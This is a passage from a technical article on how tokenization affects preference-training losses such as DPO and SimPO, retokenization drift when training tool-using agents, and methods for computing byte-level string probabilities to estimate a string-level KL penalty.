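Real models put far less probability on non-canonical segmentations than in this example, so the error is smaller. For preferred responses, the error is at most −log q_ref(s), the gain from a policy becoming fully canonical. This is about 3.5 nats per 1,000 characters for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, which adds 0.35 to the implicit reward with β = 0.1. The rejected response would probably become more canonical too, which would cancel part of the gain. The gain would usually be much smaller for instruction-tuned models answering prompts.

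Rejected responses have no such limit. Suppose the canonical first token of a rejected response has a probability of 0.5, and a non-canonical first token of the same text has a probability of 0.001. Assume that the rest of the text is equally likely after either one. If training lowers only the logit of the canonical token, the probabilities of all other tokens rise in proportion. When the log-probability of the canonical sequence has fallen by 3.9 nats, that of the string has fallen by 3.7, so the error is small. But when the canonical sequence has fallen by 10 nats, the string has fallen by only 5.5, and when the policy does produce the string, it nearly always uses the non-canonical tokenization.

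Im and colleagues typically found a drop of 10 nats at the lowest token of a response. Still, the calculation is close to a worst case. The network shares weights, so training that makes `T|hing` less probable presumably makes `Th|ing` less probable too. Im and colleagues measured the stored token sequences, so we can't tell from their results where the lost probability went. Comparing the share of non-canonical samples before and after DPO would be a simple first test. The low starting rates suggest that the effect is small in most runs, except where training changes a single token's probability very sharply.

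### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model and score each response by its average log-probability per token:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l) − γ )

Here γ is a target for how far the preferred response's score should exceed the other's.

SimPO divides by |y| to counter length bias. Longer responses usually have lower total log-probabilities, so when the preferred response is the longer one, training on totals has to inflate its probability a great deal before it scores higher. Meng and colleagues also want the training score to match the average log-probability that some decoders use to rank candidate texts. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs.

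The SimPO paper tested dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens separately and also added this division to DPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. The Base model had only supervised fine-tuning before preference training, and the Instruct model was an existing instruction-tuned release.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
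| SimPO without division by length | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with division by length | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Without dividing by length, SimPO produced long and repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for full SimPO and 0.59 for DPO. DPO's correlation falls between the two because subtracting the reference model's log-probability partly corrects for length.

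SimPO has no KL penalty, explicit or implicit. Meng and colleagues report that the KL divergence from the starting model still stayed fairly small, which they credit to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. However, they measured it on held-out preferred responses, and it could have been larger on the policy's own responses.

In later SimPO experiments, the results depended heavily on the learning rate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 78.5% of a set of school math problems before training. After SimPO, it solved 77.9% with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, but only 57.4% with 10⁻⁶. However, the higher rate gave much better results on AlpacaEval 2.

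### Length-normalized DPO

DPO with division by length keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratios:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − (β/|y_l|) · log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] )

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning Llama models into assistants, popularized length-normalized DPO. In a comparison on an early checkpoint, length-normalized DPO was the only method that improved the average benchmark score, from 55.7 to 57.3. Ordinary DPO reached 55.2, PPO 55.5 and SimPO 52.9. But the comparison included six settings of length-normalized DPO, with scores from 46.8 to 57.3, and only one setting of ordinary DPO, so it is weak evidence that dividing by length caused the improvement.

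Meng and colleagues also found mixed results. Dividing by length helped DPO in the Base setting, where the data had a strong length bias, but hurt it in the Instruct setting, where preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths.

*Tulu 3* settled on β = 5 and lists it as the "KL penalty coefficient". Others have used the same value since. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies it to Llama, Qwen, Apertus and OLMo models, and *Limite 1B* (2026) to a small model of its own. (*When Data is the Algorithm* also calls the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized", which is true of the version it uses but not of the original.)

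*Limite 1B* justifies dividing the reward by the number of tokens by arguing that, with a summed reward, the margin grows with that number. *SteadyThought* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, makes the same argument. This is true of longer text, because every extra sentence adds log-ratios to the sum, but splitting the same text into more tokens leaves the sum unchanged. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for the length of the text, but it also makes the reward depend on the tokenizer, which it didn't in DPO.

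This dependence remains even after perfect training. If the loss fits the preferences exactly, each response has

log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] = |y| · (r(y) − λ) / β

where λ is a constant for the prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose β = 5 and a response has a reward 0.2 above λ. If the response has 100 tokens, its log-ratio is 4 nats and the policy writes it 55 times as often as the reference model does. If the same text has 150 tokens and λ stays the same, the log-ratio is 6 nats and the factor is 403. In ordinary DPO, the number of tokens doesn't enter.

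In length-normalized DPO, a new tokenizer that lengthens all responses by the same factor has the same effect as lowering β. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's documentation, that recent Claude models use a tokenizer that produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text. With that increase, β = 5 would act like 3.8, and a developer would need β = 6.5 to restore the old balance. No single correction works for a multilingual run, because token counts for equivalent text can differ between languages by a factor of 2 to 15, according to earlier work cited in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026).

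### Two responses of 400 bytes

The division can also change which of two responses scores higher. Take a preferred and a rejected response of equal length in bytes, where the tokenizer cuts the rejected one into smaller pieces:

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 400 | 400 |
| Tokens | 100 | 150 |
| Log-probability (nats) | −120 | −150 |
| Log-probability per token | −1.20 | −1.00 |
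| Log-probability per byte | −0.300 | −0.375 |

The policy gives the preferred response a higher log-probability in total and per byte, but a lower one per token. The rejected response has a higher per-token average because its total is divided by more tokens. This might happen when the rejected response is full of numbers or rare names, because the later pieces of a split word are often easy to predict.

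SimPO still raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, since the label decides the direction, but the size of the required gain depends on whether we divide by tokens or bytes. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred response's average log-probability must exceed the rejected one's by 0.5 nats per token to reach the target. If the rejected response's log-probability stays fixed, the preferred response's total must rise by 70 nats. If we divide by bytes instead, we can keep the same average strength by setting β to 6.4, because the two responses together have 3.2 bytes per token. The preferred response's total then needs to rise by only 32.5 nats.

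Dividing by tokens also gives the two responses different weights in the update, as in GRPO. In this example, the push up on the preferred response is 1.5 times as strong as the push down on the rejected one. Dividing by bytes would make them equal.

In length-normalized DPO, per-byte and per-token averages can order the two responses differently only if both log-ratios have the same sign. Both are negative when both responses lose probability during training, which often happens. Suppose the preferred response has lost 6 nats since the start of training and the rejected one 7.5. The preferred response can then have the better log-ratio per byte (−0.015 against −0.019) while the rejected one has the better log-ratio per token (−0.05 against −0.06).

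No published experiment appears to have divided a preference loss by bytes or characters. Other corrections for length bias also count tokens. R-DPO, for example, adds to DPO's margin a term proportional to the difference in token counts. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests R-DPO on human preferences and finds that it removes 77% to 89% of the increase in length that DPO causes, but overcorrects, making the policy prefer shorter responses.

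A direct test would be to train the same model twice on the same pairs, dividing each response's summed log-probability by its number of tokens in one run and its number of bytes in the other, with β rescaled to keep the average strength equal. For ordinary English the results would probably be close, because two answers to the same prompt usually have similar numbers of bytes per token. The results could differ more if one response contains much more code than the other, or if the two are in different languages.

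One argument for keeping tokens as the unit of length is that SimPO then divides by the same token count as a decoder that ranks candidates by average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues wanted this match. But ordinary sampling never computes the average, so the argument applies mainly to decoders that rank whole candidates.

### Different weights for different tokens

Some methods from 2026 replace DPO's plain sum with a weighted one, in which the log-ratio of each token has its own weight.

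*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) starts from an objective with a separate penalty strength β_t at each position. A small network sets each token's weight from the size of its current log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position, and the weights in each response average 1. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%, but the score on MT-Bench, another chat test, fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

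In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the initial model which of the two responses is better. They measure how much attention the model gives to each token when it answers, scale these values to sum to 1 within a response, and multiply them by the number of tokens.

Zhao and colleagues describe a large token weight as a looser KL penalty, which lets the policy move further on important tokens, while Huang and colleagues describe it as a stricter one, which guards against over-optimization where the reward is concentrated. Huang and colleagues' reading follows from the algebra. With a penalty strength of β_t, the implicit reward of a token is β_t times its log-ratio plus a constant for the context, so a larger weight in the loss corresponds to a larger β_t. Zhao and colleagues derive this formula too, but then set the weight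 to β/β_t, which reverses the relationship. A larger weight also gives the token a larger gradient, however, so in practice the policy may still move further on that token.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another approximation. When β_t varies by position, the normalizing constants depend on the preceding tokens and no longer cancel between the two responses. Moving the token boundaries would also change these constants.

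Unlike a plain sum, a weighted sum usually changes when a word splits in two. Take a response of four tokens with weights 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The first token is a word with a log-ratio of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. Now split the word into two tokens with log-ratios of 0.3 each:

- If both pieces start with the word's weight of 2, the average weight rises to 1.2. Scaling it back to 1 leaves each piece with 1.67, and the word contributes 1.0.
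- If the pieces share the word's attention equally, multiplying by the new token count of five gives each of them a weight of 1.25. The word contributes 0.75, and every other token counts 25% more than before.

In Se-DPO the starting weights would change too, because they depend on the size of each token's log-ratio, which is now half as large.

This applies to real words. Huang and colleagues report that the tokens with the highest average weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct include `doesn`, `wouldn`, `didn` and `don`, the parts of negative contractions before the apostrophe. The high weights may well reflect the importance of the negation, but the tokenizer determines which piece of the word receives them.

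Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, use only the weights 0 and 1, with 0 for every token that makes up more than 0.2% of the training responses. This removes about 50 tokens, such as the comma and "the". On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 50.4% to 53.1%. The result depends heavily on the threshold, as removing about 25 tokens gave 48.2% and removing about 100 gave 42.7%.

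Saini and colleagues also applied the same threshold to the same response pairs under three tokenizers. It removed 41% of the text's tokens with Mistral's tokenizer, 38% with Qwen2.5's and 36% with Llama 3's. Mistral's list of removed tokens includes `ing`, so that verb ending counts only when it is part of a longer token. The lists for Mistral and Qwen2.5 also include the digits 0 to 5, and both tokenizers split numbers into single digits. If the right answer is 120 and the rejected response gives 150, none of the digits in either number counts directly towards the score.

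## Agents whose text is re-encoded before training

A DPO trainer has to encode stored text, but a PPO or GRPO trainer can use the tokens that the policy sampled. If other software turns those tokens into text first, the trainer has to re-encode the text and may get tokens that the policy never sampled.

Re-encoding before training happens mostly with agents, which are models that work on a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a command line. A program called a harness sends the conversation to the model, runs any tool the model calls, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. Most harnesses use an OpenAI-style chat interface, which used to return only text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* (October 2025) describes the problem and was written by the developers of vLLM, which is software for running language models, and Agent Lightning, a Microsoft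 framework for training agents.

### How the tokens change

The simplest cause is that the policy sometimes samples non-canonical tokens. In vLLM's example, `H|AVING` becomes `HAV|ING` when the text is re-encoded. In LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, a May 2026 post about the Miles training framework, `Hel|lo` becomes the single token `Hello`.

Tool calls are another cause. The model writes its request to a tool as text, often in JSON, a format for structured data. The software parses the request into an object, then converts the object back into text for the next prompt. In an example from LMSYS, the model writes `{"name":"bash"}` and the next prompt contains `{"name": "bash"}`, with an extra space after the colon. In an example from NVIDIA, a call comes back as nested tags instead of JSON. According to vLLM, some parsers also repair invalid JSON, which hides the model's mistakes from the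 trainer.

Chat templates also cause changes. A template turns a list of messages into a single string, with markers that show who is speaking. Inference and training software may use different templates for the same model. A template may also render an old message differently once new ones follow it. The default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete the model's reasoning from before the last user message. Some harnesses send terminal output as user messages, so with these templates each new output deletes reasoning that was in the model's context a moment earlier.

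An ambiguous merge changes only the segmentation, but tool parsing and templates usually change the text as well. Dong and Qin re-applied a chat template in six test cases and rewrote a tool call in nine. The text changed in 13 of the 15 cases, and in the other two neither the text nor the tokens changed. So a string-level KL would not avoid these faults either.

### What happens to the KL estimate

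Take the case in which the text survives and only the tokens change. The policy samples some segmentation of a string s, but the trainer computes the log-ratio of the canonical tokenization c(s). As before, let q(s) and q_ref(s) be the shares of the string's probability that the policy and the reference model put on c(s). The average log-ratio is then

E[ log π(c(s)) − log π_ref(c(s)) ] = string-level KL + E[ log q(s) − log q_ref(s) ]

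where both averages are over strings that the policy writes. In the true token-level KL, the last term would be the segmentation term, which is never negative. Here it is negative if the policy tends to be less canonical than the reference model, and it can outweigh the string-level KL.

This happens in the earlier toy example, where the policy splits "ab" into two tokens half the time and the reference model does so only 2% of the time.

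| Response as sampled | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio of sampled tokens | Log-ratio after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ab" as one token | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| "ab" as two tokens | 0.25 | 0.01 | 3.22 | −0.67 |
| "c" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.64 | −0.34 |

The true token-level KL is 0.64 nats and the string-level KL is 0, but the trainer's estimate averages −0.34. More samples would not correct the estimate, because the trainer is averaging the wrong quantity. If the policy split "ab" 90% of the time, the true token-level KL would rise to 1.60 nats and the estimate would fall to −1.14.

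A negative average at least shows that something is wrong. The k3 estimator is never negative, and it would average 0.14 nats here, which would look normal.

The wrong estimate also leads to the wrong update. Suppose we train this policy on the KL penalty alone, putting k1 in the reward and using the average reward as the baseline. If the policy is a table of logits and the trainer has the sampled tokens, the policy returns to the reference model. With re-encoded tokens, the trainer receives only `ab` and `c`, and the updates stop once those two have the same log-ratio. By then the policy writes "ab" 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference model, and the token-level KL is still 0.64 nats.

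Importance sampling is the usual correction for data from a slightly different distribution. It weights each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. According to vLLM, token-level importance sampling can't correct retokenization. In the toy example, the trainer never receives `a|b`, so it has no `a|b` sample to weight.

The error is smaller at more realistic rates. In an earlier example, the rates of non-canonical tokenization were 5% for the policy and 0.5% for the reference model. At those rates, the re-encoded estimate is 0.046 nats below the string-level KL. The segmentation term in that example was at least 0.071 nats, so the total error is at least 0.12 nats per response.

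When an agent takes several turns, the trainer may also evaluate the right response tokens in the wrong context, for example because a template has deleted some reasoning. This can happen even if every token is canonical. Suppose the policy's next token is "search" with probability 0.9 in the context it actually read. In the trainer's version of the context, the policy gives "search" 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.8, and the only alternative is "answer". The average log-ratio is then 0.9 × log(0.6/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.4/0.2), or −0.19 nats.

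### Measured effects on training

In Dong and Qin's audit of mathematics answers, re-encoding changed at most 0.08% of the tokens in any setting. They also checked the boundaries between tool output and model text in school math solutions with calculator results. Encoding each solution all at once, instead of piece by piece, changed the tokens at only 19 of 8,564 boundaries. At all 19, the encoder merged an equals sign with the decimal point or minus sign after it.

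In *AT2PO*, Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest report of damage from re-encoding. They trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. When they ran the published code of an earlier method, Tree-GRPO, on Qwen3 models, training often collapsed very early. The code converted each response to text, added the search results and encoded everything again before the update. When they kept the sampled tokens instead, the policy's entropy and gradient norm stayed stable on Qwen3-4B, with no sign of collapse.

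That comparison is good evidence that the text-based pipeline was at fault. It is weaker evidence that ambiguous merges in particular were the cause, because Zong and colleagues don't say how many tokens changed or how. Qwen3 models wrote almost no non-canonical responses in Dong and Qin's audit, so it would be surprising if merges alone ruined a run. But search agents write longer and more varied text, and a change early in a conversation alters the context of everything after it.

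Dong and Qin tested the effect on accuracy directly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a fixed set of responses to school math problems, once with the sampled tokens and once with a tenth of the tokens split in two. The runs with the sampled tokens were more accurate in 14 of 18 pairs, by an average of 1.6 percentage points across all pairs, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Their pre-registered analysis dropped two pairs in which the run with sampled tokens did very badly, and gave an average advantage of 2.9 points (1.0 to 4.6). They prefer the first figure because dropping those pairs favours the sampled tokens.

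So even splitting 10% of tokens, more than 100 times the highest rate in the audit, had a small and uncertain effect on accuracy. Changing only the order of the training batches moved final accuracy with a standard deviation of 9.9 points between paired runs. But the experiment had no KL penalty and no tools, so it doesn't test either of the errors in the KL estimate.

### Numerical mismatch is a different fault

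The inference software and the training software can also assign different probabilities to the same tokens. They use different low-level code and add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines this mismatch as the difference between the two log-probabilities of a sampled token, given the same weights and context.

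This fault can also ruin training. In one of the paper's experiments with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with ordinary inference software, but reached 0.753 with an engine that reproduced the trainer's arithmetic exactly. KL estimates don't always reveal the problem. In a GRPO run where the trainer recomputed the probabilities, the k1 and k3 estimates between the current and previous policy stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

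Importance sampling can help here, because the sampler and the trainer both assign a probability to the same token sequence. Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed such a correction, and several training frameworks have adopted it. The more thorough solution is to make the two programs' arithmetic identical. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run in which the KL between the sampler and the trainer was exactly zero, but training was 2.4 times slower. A newer method, vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), has an overhead of 25%.

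Retokenization and inexact arithmetic are separate problems, and keeping the sampled tokens prevents only the first. A developer can tell them apart by comparing the token identifiers (the numbers that stand for tokens) before comparing probabilities.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, addressed both re-encoding and rounding differences in a 122-billion-parameter agent that works in a Linux terminal. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used. They kept the sampled tokens and made the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of experts. The two fixes together reduced the average log-probability gap between sampler and trainer from 0.021 to 0.013, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

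Under the second fix, the policy used the recorded experts while the reference model still selected its own, so the KL was positive before training had changed any weights. Yang and colleagues therefore turned the KL penalty off.

### Keeping the sampled tokens

The remedy for retokenization is to save the token identifiers produced during sampling and train on them directly, which developers call token-in, token-out. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the identifiers along with the text. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) summarizes the method as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded." The training loop stores the sampled tokens in a buffer and decodes a copy to determine which tool to run. When the tool returns a result, the loop encodes only the new message and appends its tokens to the buffer.

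The loop gets those tokens by rendering a dummy conversation with and without the tool message and taking the difference. This works only if the shorter version is an exact prefix of the longer one. Hugging Face tested the templates of 19 model families, and 18 passed. The exception was Qwen3, whose template puts an empty reasoning block in the last assistant message and removes it when another message follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

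The test covers only tool messages. It isn't sufficient for harnesses that add user messages mid-task, because those messages can cause the template to delete old reasoning. Miles includes modified templates that keep the reasoning, but they make contexts longer, and a model trained with them may later run with a default template that deletes its reasoning.

The inference software must also read the stored tokens on the next turn. Otherwise, as He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, the trainer can evaluate a response in a context that the policy never read. Suppose the policy samples `h|aving`, the next prompt contains `hav|ing`, and the trainer puts `h|aving` back. The first response is now correct, but the policy wrote the second one after reading `hav|ing`, and the trainer evaluates it after `h|aving`.

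Yang and colleagues' check for drift does not detect changes in a token's context. They report that, in a run with 1,402 samples, 0.0000% of the tokens in the loss had drifted. However, when the next prompt contained a re-encoded copy of a response, their software put the originally sampled tokens in the training sequence. The policy had therefore sampled every token in the loss, but a token's context in training could differ from the context used when it was sampled.

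### What it costs

The safest approach is to make each call to the model a separate training sample, with exactly the prompt that the model read. But an agent may call the model dozens of times for one task, and the trainer then has to process the same long history for each call. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with merging calls that continue the same conversation. Three training steps took 1,185 updates and 189.5 minutes with separate samples, and 218 updates and 35.2 minutes with merged ones.

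He and colleagues merge two calls only when the tokens match exactly, and otherwise start a new sample. Retokenization then slows training rather than making it wrong, but it also changes how many samples a task produces. In their coding experiments, each attempt at a task produced 2.4 samples on average. Some of those splits had other causes, such as harnesses that summarize old messages.

The number of samples each attempt produces can affect the update. Suppose GRPO compares a successful attempt with a failed one, with rewards of 1 and 0. The baseline should be 1/2, but if the successful attempt has become three samples and the software averages over samples, the baseline is 3/4. A KL penalty averaged over samples would also count the successful attempt three times. He et al. recommend averaging over attempts instead. Doing this for both the advantages and the loss raised their best validation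 reward from 35.0% to 38.2%, but doing it for the advantages alone lowered it to 33.1%.

Some harnesses summarize old messages when the conversation gets too long. The new token sequence then no longer extends the old one, whatever template is used. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last such change as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows. In a long task, this can leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

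### The segmentation term remains

If training keeps the tokens the policy sampled, in the contexts where it sampled them, the average log-ratio again equals the token-level KL. In the toy example, the estimate goes from −0.34 back to 0.64 nats, and the penalty again pushes the policy to split "ab" as rarely as the reference model does, although all 0.64 nats still come from the segmentation term.

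Re-encoding gives every string a single tokenization, but it doesn't remove the segmentation term correctly either. The result equals the string-level KL only if log q(s) and log q_ref(s) have the same average over the policy's strings. Otherwise, a trainer who wants the string-level KL needs the probabilities of the strings themselves.

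## Converting a token model into a byte model

A string-level KL penalty requires string probabilities. Several algorithms compute these, exactly or approximately, by making a token model predict text one byte or character at a time.

### The covering of a string

To predict the next character, we need the probability that a text starts with a given string. Vieira and colleagues calculate it from what they call the string's covering. A token sequence is in the covering if it decodes to text that starts with the string and its last token completes the string, possibly running past the end. Every text that starts with the string begins with exactly one of these sequences, so their probabilities add up to the probability we need.

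With GPT-2's tokens, the covering of "Hello, worl" contains 36,608 sequences, but a few of them have almost all the probability. `Hello|,| world`, whose last token extends one letter past the end of the string, has 98.2%. A sequence ending in another token that begins with " worl" has 1.07%, and `Hello|,| worldwide` has 0.71%. The probability that "d" comes next is the total probability for "Hello, world" divided by the total for "Hello, worl", or at least 98.9%.

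Chat software would normally encode the prompt as `Hello|,| wor|l` and continue from there. That sequence is also in the covering, but it has less than 0.002% of the probability, because GPT-2 learned from text in which " world" is a single token. The most likely continuation of that sequence gives "Hello, worlwide".

In preference training, a special token usually separates the prompt from the response. No text token can then span both the prompt and the response, so only the response needs a covering.

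### The exact algorithm and the beam

The exact algorithm reads the string one character at a time and keeps a list of token sequences that match the string so far. If the last token of a sequence runs past the current position, the algorithm drops the sequence unless the token's next character matches the string's. If a sequence ends at the current position, the algorithm extends it with every token that starts with the string's next character.

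For the string "ab" and the reference model from the toy example, the list contains `ab` and `a` after the byte "a". At "b", `ab` still matches, and `a` becomes `a|b`. Their probabilities, 0.49 and 0.01, add up to 0.5. For a complete response, the algorithm counts only the sequences that end exactly where the text ends, and multiplies each sequence's probability by the probability of the end token.

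Like the number of segmentations, the list can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Vieira and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of only `a` and `aa`. A string of ten a's then has 89 segmentations, and a string of twenty has 10,946. (They say the number doubles with each added letter, but the true factor is about 1.62.) For real text, *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the full covering of a 100-character passage would require the model to process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens on average, compared with 24 for ordinary encoding.

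Vieira and colleagues therefore use beam search. At each step, they group the sequences that differ only in an unfinished last token and keep only the K most probable groups. The running time then grows in proportion to the length of the text.

They tested the beam on the first 4,000 bytes of the WikiText test set. They measured its error as the Jensen–Shannon distance between its next-byte distributions and those from a beam of K = 128. The table shows the results for K = 8.

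| Model | Error per byte | Bytes per second | Bits per byte, canonical tokens | Bits per byte, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.00004 | 65 | 0.76 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.00004 | 27 | 0.66 | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | 0.00005 | 27 | 0.93 | 0.761 |
| phi-4, 14 billion | 0.00004 | 17 | 0.68 | 0.562 |

A beam of K = 2 is faster, at 21 to 115 bytes per second, and has an error of 0.00016 to 0.00065. At K = 128, the speed falls to between 2 and 5 bytes per second. K has almost no effect on the bits per byte.

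Counting non-canonical sequences lowered the bits per byte by 16% to 19%. For the smallest Llama model, the difference is more than 80 nats per 1,000 bytes. If the same difference held for the responses of a policy that wrote only canonical sequences, its segmentation term would be that large.

Other measurements are far smaller. Chirkova and colleagues found a gap of 3.5 nats per 1,000 characters for GPT-2 on Wikipedia. Hayase and colleagues compared the beam with a method that counts only canonical sequences. They used a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters and text from the training data of another model, OLMo 2. Both methods had a loss of 0.986 nats per byte, with a standard error of 0.003. A gain like the one on WikiText would have lowered the loss by about 0.09 nats per byte.

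The unusual spacing in WikiText may explain part of the disagreement, and 4,000 bytes is a small sample. The smaller figures are probably more relevant to a policy that writes ordinary prose.

### Counting only canonical sequences

The covering is much smaller without its non-canonical members. In *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) base an algorithm on this smaller covering. They wanted to complete code that breaks off in the middle of a token and to average the predictions of models with different tokenizers.

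If we know where the last token begins, the text before it has only one canonical tokenization, which the encoder can compute. The algorithm tries each possible starting point for the last token, working backwards from the end of the string. For each one, it encodes the text before that point, looks up the tokens that could cover the rest, and removes combinations that aren't canonical. The number of starting points can't exceed the length of the longest token, however long the text is.

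To predict the next byte, the algorithm groups the remaining sequences by their next byte and adds up the probabilities in each group. It also queries the model for the tokens that could follow the canonical tokenization of the whole string so far. Each additional byte takes about one call to the model.

Phan and colleagues assume that non-canonical sequences have zero probability. This would be true of a model that had learned its canonical training data perfectly. Real models assign them some probability, which the algorithm discards.

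Hayase and colleagues also keep only canonical sequences, but find them faster. With BPE, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so their ByteSampler program only has to check pairs. Only the last few bytes can still be tokenized in more than one way.

ByteSampler also handles tokenizers that first divide the text into chunks with a rule that looks ahead, as many do, while Phan and colleagues' method doesn't. In OLMo 2's tokenizer, two single-space tokens in a row are non-canonical on their own, because the encoder would use a double-space token, but they become canonical if a "0" follows. A method that assumes every prefix of a canonical sequence is canonical would wrongly drop the two space tokens.

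The table compares the methods. Its last column gives the average number of tokens the model processed for a 100-character passage in Hayase and colleagues' test.

| Method | Sequences it counts | Treatment of non-canonical sequences | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full covering | All | Counts them all | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Beam (Vieira and colleagues) | The most probable | Counts them if they are probable enough | Depends on K |
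| Phan and colleagues | Canonical | Assumes zero probability | 73.0, or 25.6 with caching |
| ByteSampler (Hayase and colleagues) | Canonical | Assumes their probability is negligible | 24.2 |

Hayase and colleagues tested their assumption by blocking non-canonical tokens at each step. This changed the loss by 0.0003 nats per byte for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and by 0.0002 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They used text from the models' own training corpus, where non-canonical tokens should be rare.

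Both canonical-only methods work well for unfinished text, but they don't help with a string-level penalty. A complete response has only one canonical tokenization, so if we discard the others, the "string probability" of the response is just the probability of its canonical tokens. The log-ratio is then the same as the one a trainer gets by re-encoding the response, with the same error. Multiplying ByteSampler's next-byte probabilities gives a slightly different number, because ByteSampler rescales the remaining probabilities at each step, but the product still doesn't count the response's non-canonical tokenizations.

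Of the practical methods, only the beam counts them.

### Estimating the string-level KL

We can estimate the string-level KL in four steps:

1. Sample N token sequences from the policy, at temperature 1 and without dropping any tokens.
2. Decode each one to a string s.
3. Calculate log π(s) and log π_ref(s) by summing over segmentations.
4. Average the differences, log π(s) − log π_ref(s), over the N samples.

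If the sums are exact, the average is correct, because decoding a sampled token sequence gives a sample from the policy's distribution over strings. In the toy example, the estimate is 0 for every sample, whether the policy produced `ab` or `a|b`.

A beam leaves some segmentations out. Let m(s) and m_ref(s) be the shares of the string's probability that the sums for the policy and the reference model include. The estimate then averages

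string-level KL + E[ log m(s) − log m_ref(s) ]

Each sum is too small, but the error in the difference can have either sign. If both sums leave out the same share, the errors cancel. If a very narrow beam kept only `ab` in the toy example, it would include half of the policy's probability for "ab" and 98% of the reference model's. The estimate would be −0.34 nats, the same as with re-encoded tokens. A wider beam would correct this, but drawing more samples would not.

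The error can matter even with real models. In Vieira and colleagues' results, the bits per byte at K = 8 and K = 128 differ by up to 0.0004, or about 0.3 nats per 1,000 bytes. The segmentation term is probably only a few hundredths of a nat for a typical policy that answers prompts, so the approximation could add a larger error than it removes. Much of this error should cancel when the policy is still close to the reference model, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

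The beam can also fail completely when no candidate matches the next byte. In Hayase and colleagues' test, this happened for 25.6% of texts at K = 1 and 1.4% at K = 128. A trainer could prevent these failures by always keeping the token sequence that the policy sampled.

Vieira and colleagues warn that the beam has to be very large if a model spreads its probability over many segmentations, as it might after training on randomly split text. The segmentation term can also be large for these models, so the estimator needs the least computation when there is little to correct.

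### Cost and gradients

An ordinary trainer can score all the tokens of a finished response in one parallel pass, but the beam must go through the response in order because the candidates at each byte depend on which ones survived the previous byte. At the speed in the table, Llama 3.1 8B takes 37 seconds to score a 1,000-byte response with K = 8. Scoring it under both the policy and the reference model takes 75 seconds, so a batch of 512 such responses would take more than ten hours on a single GPU of the kind Vieira and colleagues used. A larger cluster or better software could shorten this, but the extra computation would still be considerable.

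Gradients can pass through the sum. The gradient of log π(s) is an average of the gradients of log π(y) over the included segmentations, weighted by each one's share of their total probability. The choice of which segmentations to keep has no gradient, so the software would have to treat the list as fixed. It would also need to store intermediate results for every segmentation on the list, which takes more memory.

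Differentiating the sampled estimate would also repeat the mistake of putting k1 in the loss, so the better option is to subtract the string's log-ratio from the reward. The gradient is then

E[ (log π(s) − log π_ref(s)) · ∇ log π(y) ]

where y is the token sequence that the policy sampled. This is the correct gradient of the string-level KL, and it doesn't require differentiating the sum over segmentations. An existing PPO trainer would only need a different number in the reward.

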